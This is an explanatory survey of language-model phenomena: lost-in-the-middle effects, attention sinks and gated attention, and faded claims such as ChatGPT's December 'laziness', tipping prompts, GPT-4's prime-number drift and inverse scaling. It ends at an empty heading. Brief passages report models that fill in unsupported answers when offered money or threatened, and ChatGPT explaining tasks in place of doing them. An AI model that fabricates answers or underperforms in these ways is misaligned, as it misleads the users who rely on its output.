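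An encoding that favours nearby tokens counteracts the advantage of tokens at the start of the text. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the attention weights, such a preference always shifts influence towards recent tokens. The eight-token example can also show this if the plain average is replaced with one in which each step back in the text reduces a token's weight by 10 or 20 per cent. ALiBi reduces the weights in this way when all the content scores are equal.

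| Reduction per step back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.316 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.084 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.120 | 0.385 |

With a 10 per cent reduction, the lowest weight is at token 4, so the trough is in the middle. With a 20 per cent reduction, the start no longer has an advantage, and influence rises almost steadily towards the end. The second case resembles what *HELMET* found in very long inputs and what Liu and colleagues found in the smallest Llama-2 model, although neither experiment isolated the encoding as the cause.

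Together, the mask and residual connection can thus give a U, a slope or a collapse onto the first token. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) find more generally that the mask can strengthen early positions and the residual connection can preserve an advantage of late ones, but neither forces a U-shape. Their proof of a U-shape requires additional conditions. These results contradict Chowdhury's claim that the effect is structurally inevitable in deep transformers that predict text from left to right. Huan and Yuan also derive how each training step changes the profile.

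Chowdhury also dismisses attempts to reduce the effect by changing the position encoding, since his untrained models had the same curve without it. But his argument concerns rotary encoding at the start of training, when all attention scores are close to zero. Once the model has learned to match queries with keys, the rotation affects the scores. ALiBi subtracts its penalty whatever the queries and keys contain, so it should affect the curve from the first training step. Rescaling the rotary encoding also reportedly reduces the effect in trained models. Position encoding probably doesn't cause the curve, since models with either kind of encoding show it, but it influences the depth and position of the trough.

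### What training asks for

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) look for the cause in the tasks that models are trained on. Their paper shares its main title, *Lost in the Middle*, with Liu and colleagues'. People who memorise a list also recall its first and last items best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. Some psychologists regard the advantage of recent items as a sensible adaptation, because whatever came up recently in news, emails and conversation is likely to come up again. Salvatore and colleagues propose that language models adapt similarly, since some of their training text requires information from anywhere in the context and some mainly requires the most recent information.

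They tested this by training models with the designs of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free-recall task, a model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running-span task, it had to repeat the last n items, with n chosen at random from 1 to 7. The last item was therefore needed in every trial and the seventh from last in one trial out of seven, while earlier items were never needed.

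| Training task | GPT-2 models | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | nearly perfect, starting from the first items | nearly perfect, starting from the first items |
| Running span | best on the most recent items | best on the most recent items |
| Both together | U-shaped accuracy | nearly perfect, starting from either end |

The combined task produced the curve in the GPT-2 models without any natural text. Salvatore and colleagues found the same with a task closer to ordinary next-token prediction. A model saw a list of symbols, then part of the list again, and had to continue from there. When the repeated part could come from anywhere in the list, accuracy was close to its maximum at every position. When half the prompts drew on any position and half mainly on late ones, the curve appeared, though it was again much weaker for Llama.

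The advantage of recent items follows from the running-span task, which tests them more often. The early advantage needs another explanation, because free recall tests all positions equally. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes a list one item at a time, recalled items at the start of the list best. T5, whose encoder lets every position draw on all the others, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to begin its recall at any of them. They conclude that the early advantage arises when a task tests all positions equally and the model processes the list in one direction. Attention sinks also contribute, since interfering with attention to the first token removed the early advantage.

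These experiments change the training task while keeping the model's design fixed, which the purely architectural papers don't do. They show that a certain mixture of tasks can produce the U-shaped curve, but not that ordinary text contains such a mixture. T5 and the recurrent network also differ in many ways besides the direction of processing. And free recall on its own didn't make the transformers less accurate in the middle, but affected only the order in which they listed the items.

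### Influence is not accuracy

The architectural papers measure influence, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on whether the right answer scores higher than the alternatives. Chowdhury states that his measure isn't one of retrieval, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to accuracy for future work.

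A token can be influential without helping to answer a question. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents, influence in the trained model spiked where one excerpt gave way to the next. These boundaries carry information about how the text is organised, but they needn't contain any answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged influence over ordinary web text, where the latest words usually matter most for predicting the next one, so a large influence at the end is appropriate.

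A model can make full use of a position that has little influence on average. Attention takes a plain average only when all scores are equal. If one relevant token has a score 5 higher than seven others, it gets 96 per cent of the weight, wherever it is. Among 1,000 tokens, the same lead would give it only 13 per cent, but a lead of 10 would bring it back to 96 per cent. Training can produce such leads, so a model may retrieve a fact from the middle perfectly even though an average token there has hardly any effect.

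In Liu and colleagues' key-value task, stating the key at the start as well as the end removed the trough in accuracy. The weights, mask and residual connections were the same with or without the repetition. An architectural bias in influence may well have been present in both conditions, but it didn't determine how often the model was right.

### Where the accounts disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we distinguish influence from accuracy. An untrained model can't answer questions, so its curve can only show influence. Training starts from that curve and might deepen or remove its trough. Chowdhury found that the trough in influence became deeper, both in the fully trained model and in a fresh one during its first 100 training steps. That result is compatible with Salvatore and colleagues' finding that accuracy was even across positions when the task's demands were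 too.

The accounts conflict over what ordinary training can achieve. Chowdhury argues that the training signal weakens in the same proportion as influence, so a model learns to use the middle more slowly than the ends, and ordinary next-token prediction does too little to make up for this. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the middle suffers because the task requires information from it less often than from the end. If they are right, changing how often the task requires each part of the context should change how well the model uses that part, without any change to the model's design.

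Architecture alone doesn't easily explain some results. MPT-30B had the same mask, depth and encoding before and after instruction fine-tuning, but the gap in accuracy between its best and worst positions more than halved. A Llama design had almost no curve on tasks that gave GPT-2 a clear one, although both have a causal mask and residual connections. Liu and colleagues also tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask over the passages. On inputs within the 2,048-token length used in training, its accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points. On longer inputs, it too did worse in the middle. A mask over the passages can't have caused that drop, so the unfamiliar input lengths probably contributed.

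Training on long texts also appears to help. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it continued pretraining on long inputs. At first the model gave the right answer a low probability when the relevant sentence was 30 to 80 per cent of the way through an input of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank considerably as training went on, which is evidence against an insurmountable architectural limit, though Chowdhury doesn't claim there is one. The result doesn't show that demand caused the weakness, because the extra training changed both the length of the texts the model was trained on and the positions of the information it had to use.

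The demand account does little to explain why an untrained network already favours both ends of the input, or why the profile in trained models can be predicted so closely without looking at the text. No one has measured the demand in real pretraining data either, which would require estimating how often the next word depends on information at each point in the preceding text.

### An experiment that would separate them

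Chowdhury identifies the missing test as training a model specifically to use the middle of its context. The comparison would be most informative if several copies of one transformer started from the same random weights and trained on the same amount of data, differing only in where the needed information appeared. Salvatore and colleagues compared training that required information equally from all positions with training that required recent items, but had no condition in which the middle mattered most. Each account on its own predicts the following accuracy.

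| Where training places the needed information | If the architecture decides | If the demand decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | lower in the middle | no trough in the middle |
| Mostly at both ends | lower in the middle | lower in the middle |
| Mostly in the middle | still lower in the middle | highest in the middle |

The third row separates the accounts most clearly, but the speed of learning matters as well as the final score. If the architecture only puts the middle at a disadvantage, a model trained with even demand across positions should learn to use the middle later than the ends, or need more examples to learn it. A test given only at the end of training would not show this difference, so the result would seem to favour the demand account.

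The inputs would have to be thousands of tokens long, because on lists of 64 items some models score nearly perfectly at every position, which would hide any difference. Repeating each condition with another position encoding, and with the output of attention scaled down, would show how much the encoding and the attention output each contribute. Measuring both influence and accuracy throughout training would also show whether a deeper trough in influence leads to more wrong answers, which both architectural papers leave open.

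## Attention sinks, from a memory-saving failure to a mechanism

When a transformer writes a long text, each new token draws on the keys and values of all earlier ones. The model stores these in a cache, which takes more memory as the text grows. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. But Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that a model's predictions get much worse once the first tokens leave the cache, even when those tokens are thousands of positions back.

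They measured this with perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. At a perplexity of 5, the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among five tokens. These are the results for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

| What the cache holds | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
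| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks in place of the first tokens work almost as well as the original words, so the position of those tokens matters much more than their content. The damage from dropping them varied between models. Keeping four early tokens cut perplexity from 3,360 to 9.59 for Llama-2-7B, but only from 17.90 to 12.12 for Falcon-7B.

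Discarding the cache and recomputing the whole window of recent tokens for every new token also avoids the collapse. This probably works because the model then treats the oldest token in the window as the start of the text. Keeping four early tokens in the cache is up to 22 times faster. Models using this faster method stayed stable over 4 million tokens, though they could still use only the text in the cache.

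Xiao and colleagues found that attention heads beyond the first two layers of Llama-2-7B directed a large share of their attention to the first token. They called such a token an attention sink.

### Why the weights need somewhere to go

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when it finds no relevant token. Suppose a head can attend to the first token and three recent ones, A, B and C. Their values, simplified to single numbers, are 0, 6, −3 and 9. The first token always gets a score of 5, while each of the others gets 8 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

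| Situation | Weight on first token | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant, first token kept | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Nothing relevant, first token discarded | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 4.00 |
| A relevant, first token kept | 0.047 | 0.952 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 5.71 |
| A relevant, first token discarded | – | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 6.00 |

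When a head has no relevant token to attend to, it adds almost nothing to the model's representation if the first token is present, but adds the average of three irrelevant values if that token has been discarded. Discarding the sink therefore makes every such head add noise, in layer after layer, though it hardly affects heads that have a relevant token to attend to. The value of 0 is an idealisation, although Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that sink tokens tend to have unusually small values.

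The first token is a convenient sink because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it. Xiao and colleagues suggested that models use several early tokens as sinks because their training texts don't all start with the same token. To test this, they trained three small models with 160 million parameters each. The first had the standard design, and the second had a trainable placeholder token at the start of every text. The third added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, the formula that turns scores into attention weights, so that the weights could add up to less than one.

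| Model | No early tokens kept | 1 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Placeholder token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |

The placeholder model needed only its one dedicated sink, as predicted. The third model's heads could leave attention unused, yet it depended on the early tokens even more than the ordinary model did. This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the softmax argument. It probably occurs because the extra 1 acts like an empty token with a fixed score of 0. A head can use it only by pushing all the other scores well below 0, and giving the first token a high score may be easier to learn.

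### Massive activations

In the middle layers, the first token's representation also usually contains a few numbers that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers turn its representation towards the same direction whatever text follows. In one or two early layers, the feed-forward network responds very strongly to that direction and writes huge values into a few dimensions of the representation. The residual connection carries these values forward until a late layer roughly cancels them by adding values of opposite sign.

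In seven models, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations at the start of a text, but rarely did so elsewhere. Most of the tokens that didn't produce them at the start were rare characters whose embeddings had stayed close to their starting values, as those of under-trained tokens do.

To see how this helps create a sink, consider normalisation. Before each attention step, the model rescales every position's representation to a standard length. Here are two tokens, each represented by four numbers, with and without a massive activation in the last place:

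| Token | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First, ordinary | (1, 2, −1, 1) | (0.76, 1.51, −0.76, 0.76) |
| Second, ordinary | (−2, 1, 3, 1) | (−1.03, 0.52, 1.55, 0.52) |
| First, with massive activation | (1, 2, −1, 900) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 2.00) |
| Second, with massive activation | (−2, 1, 3, 900) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 2.00) |

The massive activation removes nearly all the differences between the two tokens. The first token therefore has almost the same key in every text, so heads can learn queries that reliably give that key a high score.

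### Cause or coincidence

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, conclude that massive activations, not softmax, cause sinks. In Qwen3-4B the activations appear abruptly in layer 7, and strong sinks follow. Before each later attention step, Shi and colleagues also blanked out the first token's numbers in the places that normalisation amplifies most, and this weakened the sinks.

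Sun and colleagues describe much the same route from activations to sinks, but dispute that sinks depend on it. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio measures how many heads have a strong sink, not the share of attention the first token receives.

| Design or training | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
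| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard design, training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the middle three rows, sinks remain even though the activations have shrunk to a small fraction of their usual size. In the last row, the activations are ten times larger than usual, but most of the sinks are gone. Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread sinks.

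The order in which the sink and the extreme activation appear also varies. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) examined 50 prompts in a Qwen3 model and found that the sink formed in layer 3 for ten of them and in layer 7 for the other forty. The extreme activation appeared in layer 6 in both groups, too late to have caused the ten early sinks.

Shi and colleagues' experiment is still good evidence that massive activations help sustain sinks in the model they studied. But it doesn't count against the softmax argument, because softmax explains why a head benefits from a sink, while massive activations explain how one token becomes easy to use as a sink in many models.

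*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces GPT-2's version of the attention sink to three parts: the vector added to the embedding at position 1; the first layer's small network, which amplifies that vector; and a constant added to every query. The amplified vector produces a key that matches the constant, so the first token gets a high attention score whatever else the query contains.

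They tested this by changing one part of the model at a time. In the unaltered model, 56.3 per cent of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text went to the first token.

| Change | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Position 1 gets the vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
| Constant removed from the queries | 25.1% |
| Key weights removed at the three places with massive activations | 36.7% |
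| Key weights removed at three random places | 56.3% |
| First word's embedding removed, position vector kept | 56.1% |

This tests the cause about as directly as possible, and the last two rows rule out the obvious alternatives. But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part of the circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. Llama models, for example, don't add position vectors. Different models apparently produce sinks through different circuits, so an intervention that removes the sink from one model may not work in another. Similarly, when Yang and Song edited how the differences between tokens' representations were spread across directions, later sinks weakened in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened in GPT-OSS.

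### What sinks are for

The softmax argument implies that a sink lets a head do nothing. Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this is useful because it limits over-mixing, the tendency of repeated averaging to make the representations of different tokens too similar. If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on a token with a value near zero, it mixes in only a tenth of what it otherwise would. The two views are compatible, but in the softmax argument the pressure to form a sink depends on how often a head has nothing relevant to attend to, whereas in Barbero and colleagues' account it depends on how much averaging the whole network does.

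A third view is that models use the sink to store information for later. This seems unlikely for the first token in an autoregressive model, because the causal mask prevents it from holding information about the rest of the text. It can supply the same fixed vector every time, which is closer to extra weights than to a memory. Full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks too, and these could store information about the preceding words. However, Sun and colleagues found that such tokens attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, which makes them resemble first tokens.

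Training experiments favour the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained very small models to find a value in a list. The first token received 31.6 per cent of attention when the models also had to predict the tokens along the way, but only 4.9 per cent when just the final answer counted. With only the answer counting, an idle head's stray output does little harm at most positions, so training puts little pressure on the model to suppress it. The models' accuracy was about the same either way, but at 32 to 33 per cent it was barely above the 25 per cent they could get by naming any value in the list.

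Sun and colleagues' results suggest something similar. When they excluded the first 2,048 positions from the training loss, the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 1.2 per cent. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next one. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the ratio only from 42.1 to 46.0 per cent. If over-mixing were the main pressure, the increase should have been larger, since longer texts give heads more to average. These comparisons didn't vary the number of layers, which should also affect over-mixing.

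### Letting heads output nothing

If sinks exist because heads have no other way to do nothing, giving them one should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, did this by adding a gate to the output of each head:

gated output = output × 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Here the gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its current representation at that position. In the earlier softmax example, a gate of 0.02 would reduce the unwanted output from 4.00 to 0.08, as the sink did.

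They trained models with 15 billion weights and compared several kinds of gate. The table shows the share of attention on the first token and the largest activation, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| On each head's output, same settings for all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 |
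| On each head's output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| On each head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gates in the last two rows sit in the same place as the successful one, but one can't vary with the text and the other can't close, and most of the sink remains in both cases. So to remove the sink, each head has to be able to shut off its own output depending on the text. The result for the gate on the values is less clear. Qiu and colleagues say that it leaves the sink in place, but attention to the first token fell by more than a third.

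Sun and colleagues repeated the test in their own models. Gates that depended on the current representation cut the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.5 per cent, while gates with fixed settings left it above 41 per cent. Perplexity barely changed, so a model can do without sinks if it has another way to suppress the output of its attention heads.

This seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that removing the sink completely makes a model worse. When they blanked out all of the first token's input to attention, the average score on five benchmarks fell from 64.43 to 37.89. But that model had learned to rely on its sink. When they fine-tuned the model with the token blanked out, it scored 62.24, which suggests that most of the damage came from removing the sink without letting the model adapt. (Blanking out a tenth of the numbers raised the score slightly, to 64.91.)

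Removing sinks may also help models handle long texts. Qiu and colleagues tested gated and ordinary models on RULER, a set of long-context tests, and the two scored almost the same within the 32,000 tokens used in training. After the team rescaled the position encoding to reach 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 at that length and the ordinary one 31.65. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the rescaling, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. The gate also changes more than the sinks, so it could be helping in some other way.

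It is not yet known whether the result holds at a million tokens. Rizwan and colleagues set out to test this in September 2026, but so far they have tried only models with about a million weights, on inputs of at most 768 tokens. Adding a gate reduced attention to the first token from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent, which means little because three training runs of the ungated model gave 8.9, 40.5 and 45.5 per cent. The gates also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so the heads never learned to output nothing.

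For the full test, they plan to measure Kimi K3, a model with gated attention and an advertised limit of one million tokens. They decided in advance that the sink counts as removed if the first token gets less than 5 per cent of attention at every length, and as still present if it gets more than 20 per cent at any length.

### Repeating one word

The sink mechanism also explains why a language model asked to repeat one word many times may comply for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Yona and colleagues (2025) traced this to the way models recognise the first token.

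In the first layer, the first token can attend only to itself, so the result of attention is simply its own value. A word that follows many copies of itself is in nearly the same situation. With rotary encoding, position affects the attention weights but not the values, and the average of identical values is that same value, whatever the weights. The only difference comes from the other tokens in the prompt, and their share shrinks as the copies accumulate. With 20 other tokens and equal scores, the copies have this share of the attention:

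| Copies of the word | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 180 | 90% |
| 1,980 | 99% |

After enough copies, the model can no longer distinguish the repeated word from a first token, so its early layers give the copies the same massive activation they give the first token. As in the normalisation example, this removes most of what identifies a token, so the copies carry little information about which word to repeat. The explanation accounts for the delay before the failure. It also implies that most words should be affected, since nearly every token produces a massive activation at the start of a text.

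GPT-2 would be a useful check. Its sink depends on the vector it adds at position 1, and repeating a word doesn't add that vector at later positions. If GPT-2 lost track of a repeated word in the same way, its failure would need another explanation.

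## Observations that faded, and where each one stopped

Other observations about language models attracted as much attention as glitch tokens but never became explained phenomena. An observation may fade because the claim was false, because people misread a real result, because newer models no longer show the effect, or because a company withdrew the only models that showed it before anyone found the cause. These outcomes are easy to confuse because in each case people just stop mentioning the observation.

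### Shorter answers in December

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and often explained how to do a task instead of doing it. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any change. Some users guessed that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December. Its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, included the date.

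Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, tested this "winter break" hypothesis on GPT-4 Turbo. In a post quoted by Willison, he describes giving the model the same coding task 954 times, with a system prompt that said it was May in half the trials and December in the other half. The average length of the answers was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 4.9 per cent. Lynch used a t-test to estimate how often chance alone would produce so large a gap, and the result was less than once in 4 million.

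The gap is still small compared with the ordinary variation between answers. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 in answer length. If the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a December answer would be shorter than a May answer in about 59 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if the month made no difference. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that users would not notice such a gap and said he could not reproduce it.

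Arawjo also argued that the t-test was invalid because the lengths don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (Van der Watt, 2023) reports no significant difference with a more suitable test. The objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds, because the test compares averages, and averages of 477 answers come close to a bell curve even when the individual lengths don't, unless a few extreme answers dominate.

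The failed replication matters more, but how much it matters depends on how many answers it sampled. A replication would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like Lynch's. CIO Dive reports that other users also had trouble reproducing the result.

Even a solid replication would not have shown that the season caused the shorter answers. Lynch compared two system prompts on one task, and many small prompt changes might alter answer length by a few per cent. To support the seasonal explanation, a test would need to cover many tasks and all twelve months, and find short answers specifically in the holiday months. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that training text written in December might be less detailed, but that the difference was small enough to be chance.

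The timing of the complaints also fits the hypothesis poorly. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School wrote in November, before any system prompt would have given the month as December, that GPT-4 might have become lazy.

The winter-break claim therefore fails the first test, reproduction by others, but this doesn't show that it is false. GPT-4 Turbo may have written slightly less for Lynch's task when told it was December.

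### Tips and threats

At about the same time, someone suggested on social media that ChatGPT gave better answers to users who offered it a tip. The evidence was that the answers got longer, which doesn't make them better. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* then reported on a study of 26 prompting strategies in which offering a tip improved quality by up to 45 per cent. That figure is the best case, so readers can't infer much about the average from it. In a post quoted by Willison (2024), Max Woolf had a strong hunch that tips worked but thought it "very hard to prove objectively".

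Part of the difficulty in testing whether offers of money change a model's answers is choosing the right comparison. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested tips of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000, along with a prompt saying that the user would not tip. That last prompt is a useful control because it mentions tipping without offering money. If it changed the answers as much as the $1,000 tip did, the money could not be the reason. *Artificial Effort* (2026) varies both whether the model is offered money and whether it is given a human persona or a standard one. If models respond to money because they imitate people, the offer should have more effect with the human persona.

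Studies of emotional wording, a related trick, have found small effects on accuracy. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually change average accuracy only slightly, and that the direction varies with the task, the model and the emotion. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) found changes ranging from a 0.1 per cent loss for angry additions to a 2.2 per cent gain for encouraging ones. Neither result is direct evidence about money or threats.

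Money and threats did have a clear effect in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), but a harmful one. Models had to label details about people from a text and abstain when the text gave no evidence. They filled in an unsupported occupation in 17.0 per cent of cases. This rose to 29.3 per cent when the prompt offered money for giving an answer, and to 25.7 per cent when it threatened to remove annotators with low accuracy. When the text contradicted what the model remembered, the incentives made almost no difference, and errors in these cases stayed at or below 0.1 per cent.

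These models may simply have treated the offer as an instruction. An offer to pay for answers but not for abstentions implies that the user wants answers. A tip for "a perfect response" doesn't imply this, so it might have no effect on the same task. The general claim that tips improve answers stops at the second test because nobody has established which tasks, models and wordings it holds for.

### The prime numbers

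In July 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4 had changed drastically in three months. They gave it 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The March version was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent. News outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

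Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100 per cent without being able to recognise a prime. They therefore tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out numbers with factors below 30 so that the models couldn't rely on clues such as the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime too, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

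A calculation shows how a changed default answer can look like a lost ability. The figures below for primes are as reported, and the others assume that the model's answer doesn't depend on the number.

| Default answer | Correct on 500 primes | Correct on 500 composites | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prime" 97.6% of the time | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| "Prime" 2.4% of the time | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

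The written reasoning also suggested that the model was guessing. For 19,997, the March version listed the possible prime divisors up to 139 and wrote that none divided it, without doing any division. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that the default answer changed because fine-tuning after March had included fewer primes and more composites.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mainly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change quickly. The same study's result for computer code illustrates this difference. Far fewer of the June version's programs ran as written, because the model had started adding other text around the code. When the researchers later removed that text, 70 per cent of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52 per cent of the March ones.

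But more than GPT-4's default had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June version often ignored a request to think step by step and just answered yes or no. When the original researchers later repeated their test with composites included, accuracy still fell, from 84 per cent to 51 per cent, which is about what guessing would give. The 84 per cent is too high for guessing, and conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that both versions were equally bad. Perhaps the new composites were easier, since many composite numbers have an obvious small factor.

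Another of the researchers' tasks suggests that the missing steps caused much of the loss. They asked GPT-4 to count the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1.

| GPT-4 version | Without a request for steps | With a request for steps |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
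| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without the request, the two versions were about equally accurate. The request made the March version much more accurate but barely helped the June version. GPT-4 had become worse at this task when prompted in the usual way, but that doesn't show it had lost the underlying ability. That distinction might not matter much to someone whose software relied on the old prompt, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge.

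The original description failed the second test, mapping the effect's conditions. Testing a few composite numbers would have exposed the problem. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed construct validity, whether a test measures what it claims to, among the hard problems in evaluating language models. This misreading was simple to correct because the researchers had made their experiments easy to repeat and OpenAI still offered both versions of the model.

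### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. To find exceptions, called inverse scaling, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest with a top prize of $100,000. They received 99 entries and awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000, but no entry met the criteria for a higher prize. Contestants had shown the trend on GPT-3 models. The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win just by exploiting some peculiarity of GPT-3. They proposed four causes:

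| Proposed cause | A winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates faulty patterns in its training text | from "if P then Q" and "Q is false", conclude that P is false |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | answer a familiar question after someone has inserted "not" |
| Correct examples in the prompt are misleading | decide whether a bet was worth taking |

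In the betting task, called hindsight neglect, the right answer depends on the expected value of the bet. For instance, a bet with a 30 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 70 per cent chance of losing $10 is worth $30 − $7, or $23 on average, so it is worth taking even if the player loses. But in all the examples in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. A model could therefore learn the wrong rule, that a bet was good if it won, and this rule gave the wrong answer to the final question.

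Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on larger models. Their largest had 540 billion weights, up from 280 billion in the contest, and was trained with five times as much computation. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Average performance over ten tasks fell with model size and then rose again. Wei and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models can do the distracting task, but only the largest can ignore it.

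McKenzie and colleagues accept that several trends reversed, and conclude that trends in small models are a poor guide to how large ones behave. They also report a reversal in the other direction, on a task where the prompt tells the model to ignore any later instructions in the input. Performance on this task first improved with size and then got worse. When GPT-4 had to repeat a sentence containing "prios", it still corrected the word to "priors".

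Most of the winning tasks stopped at the fourth test. The trend implied that even larger models would do even worse, but on seven of the eleven tasks they didn't. The original measurements were correct for the models of 2022, and some are still cited. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses hindsight neglect to illustrate inverse scaling, with plots from McKenzie and colleagues.

Other researchers still treat the question as open. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) looked for the same decline during pretraining, using ten of the winning tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models with at most 10 billion weights and models with at least 70 billion on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The small models did better on 115 of the problems (7.7 per cent), averaging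 66.1 per cent on them against the large models' 41.5 per cent.

That gap of 24.6 points is less impressive than it looks because the paper measured it on problems selected for having such a gap. Suppose five small and five large models each have an independent 60 per cent chance of solving any problem. On about 5 per cent of problems, or roughly 75 out of 1,485, at least three more small models than large ones would succeed. The small models would seem far better on those problems, even though the two groups are equally good. A sounder estimate would use some models to choose the problems and the rest to measure the gap, much as the contest did with its private models.

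### " newcom" and " petertodd"

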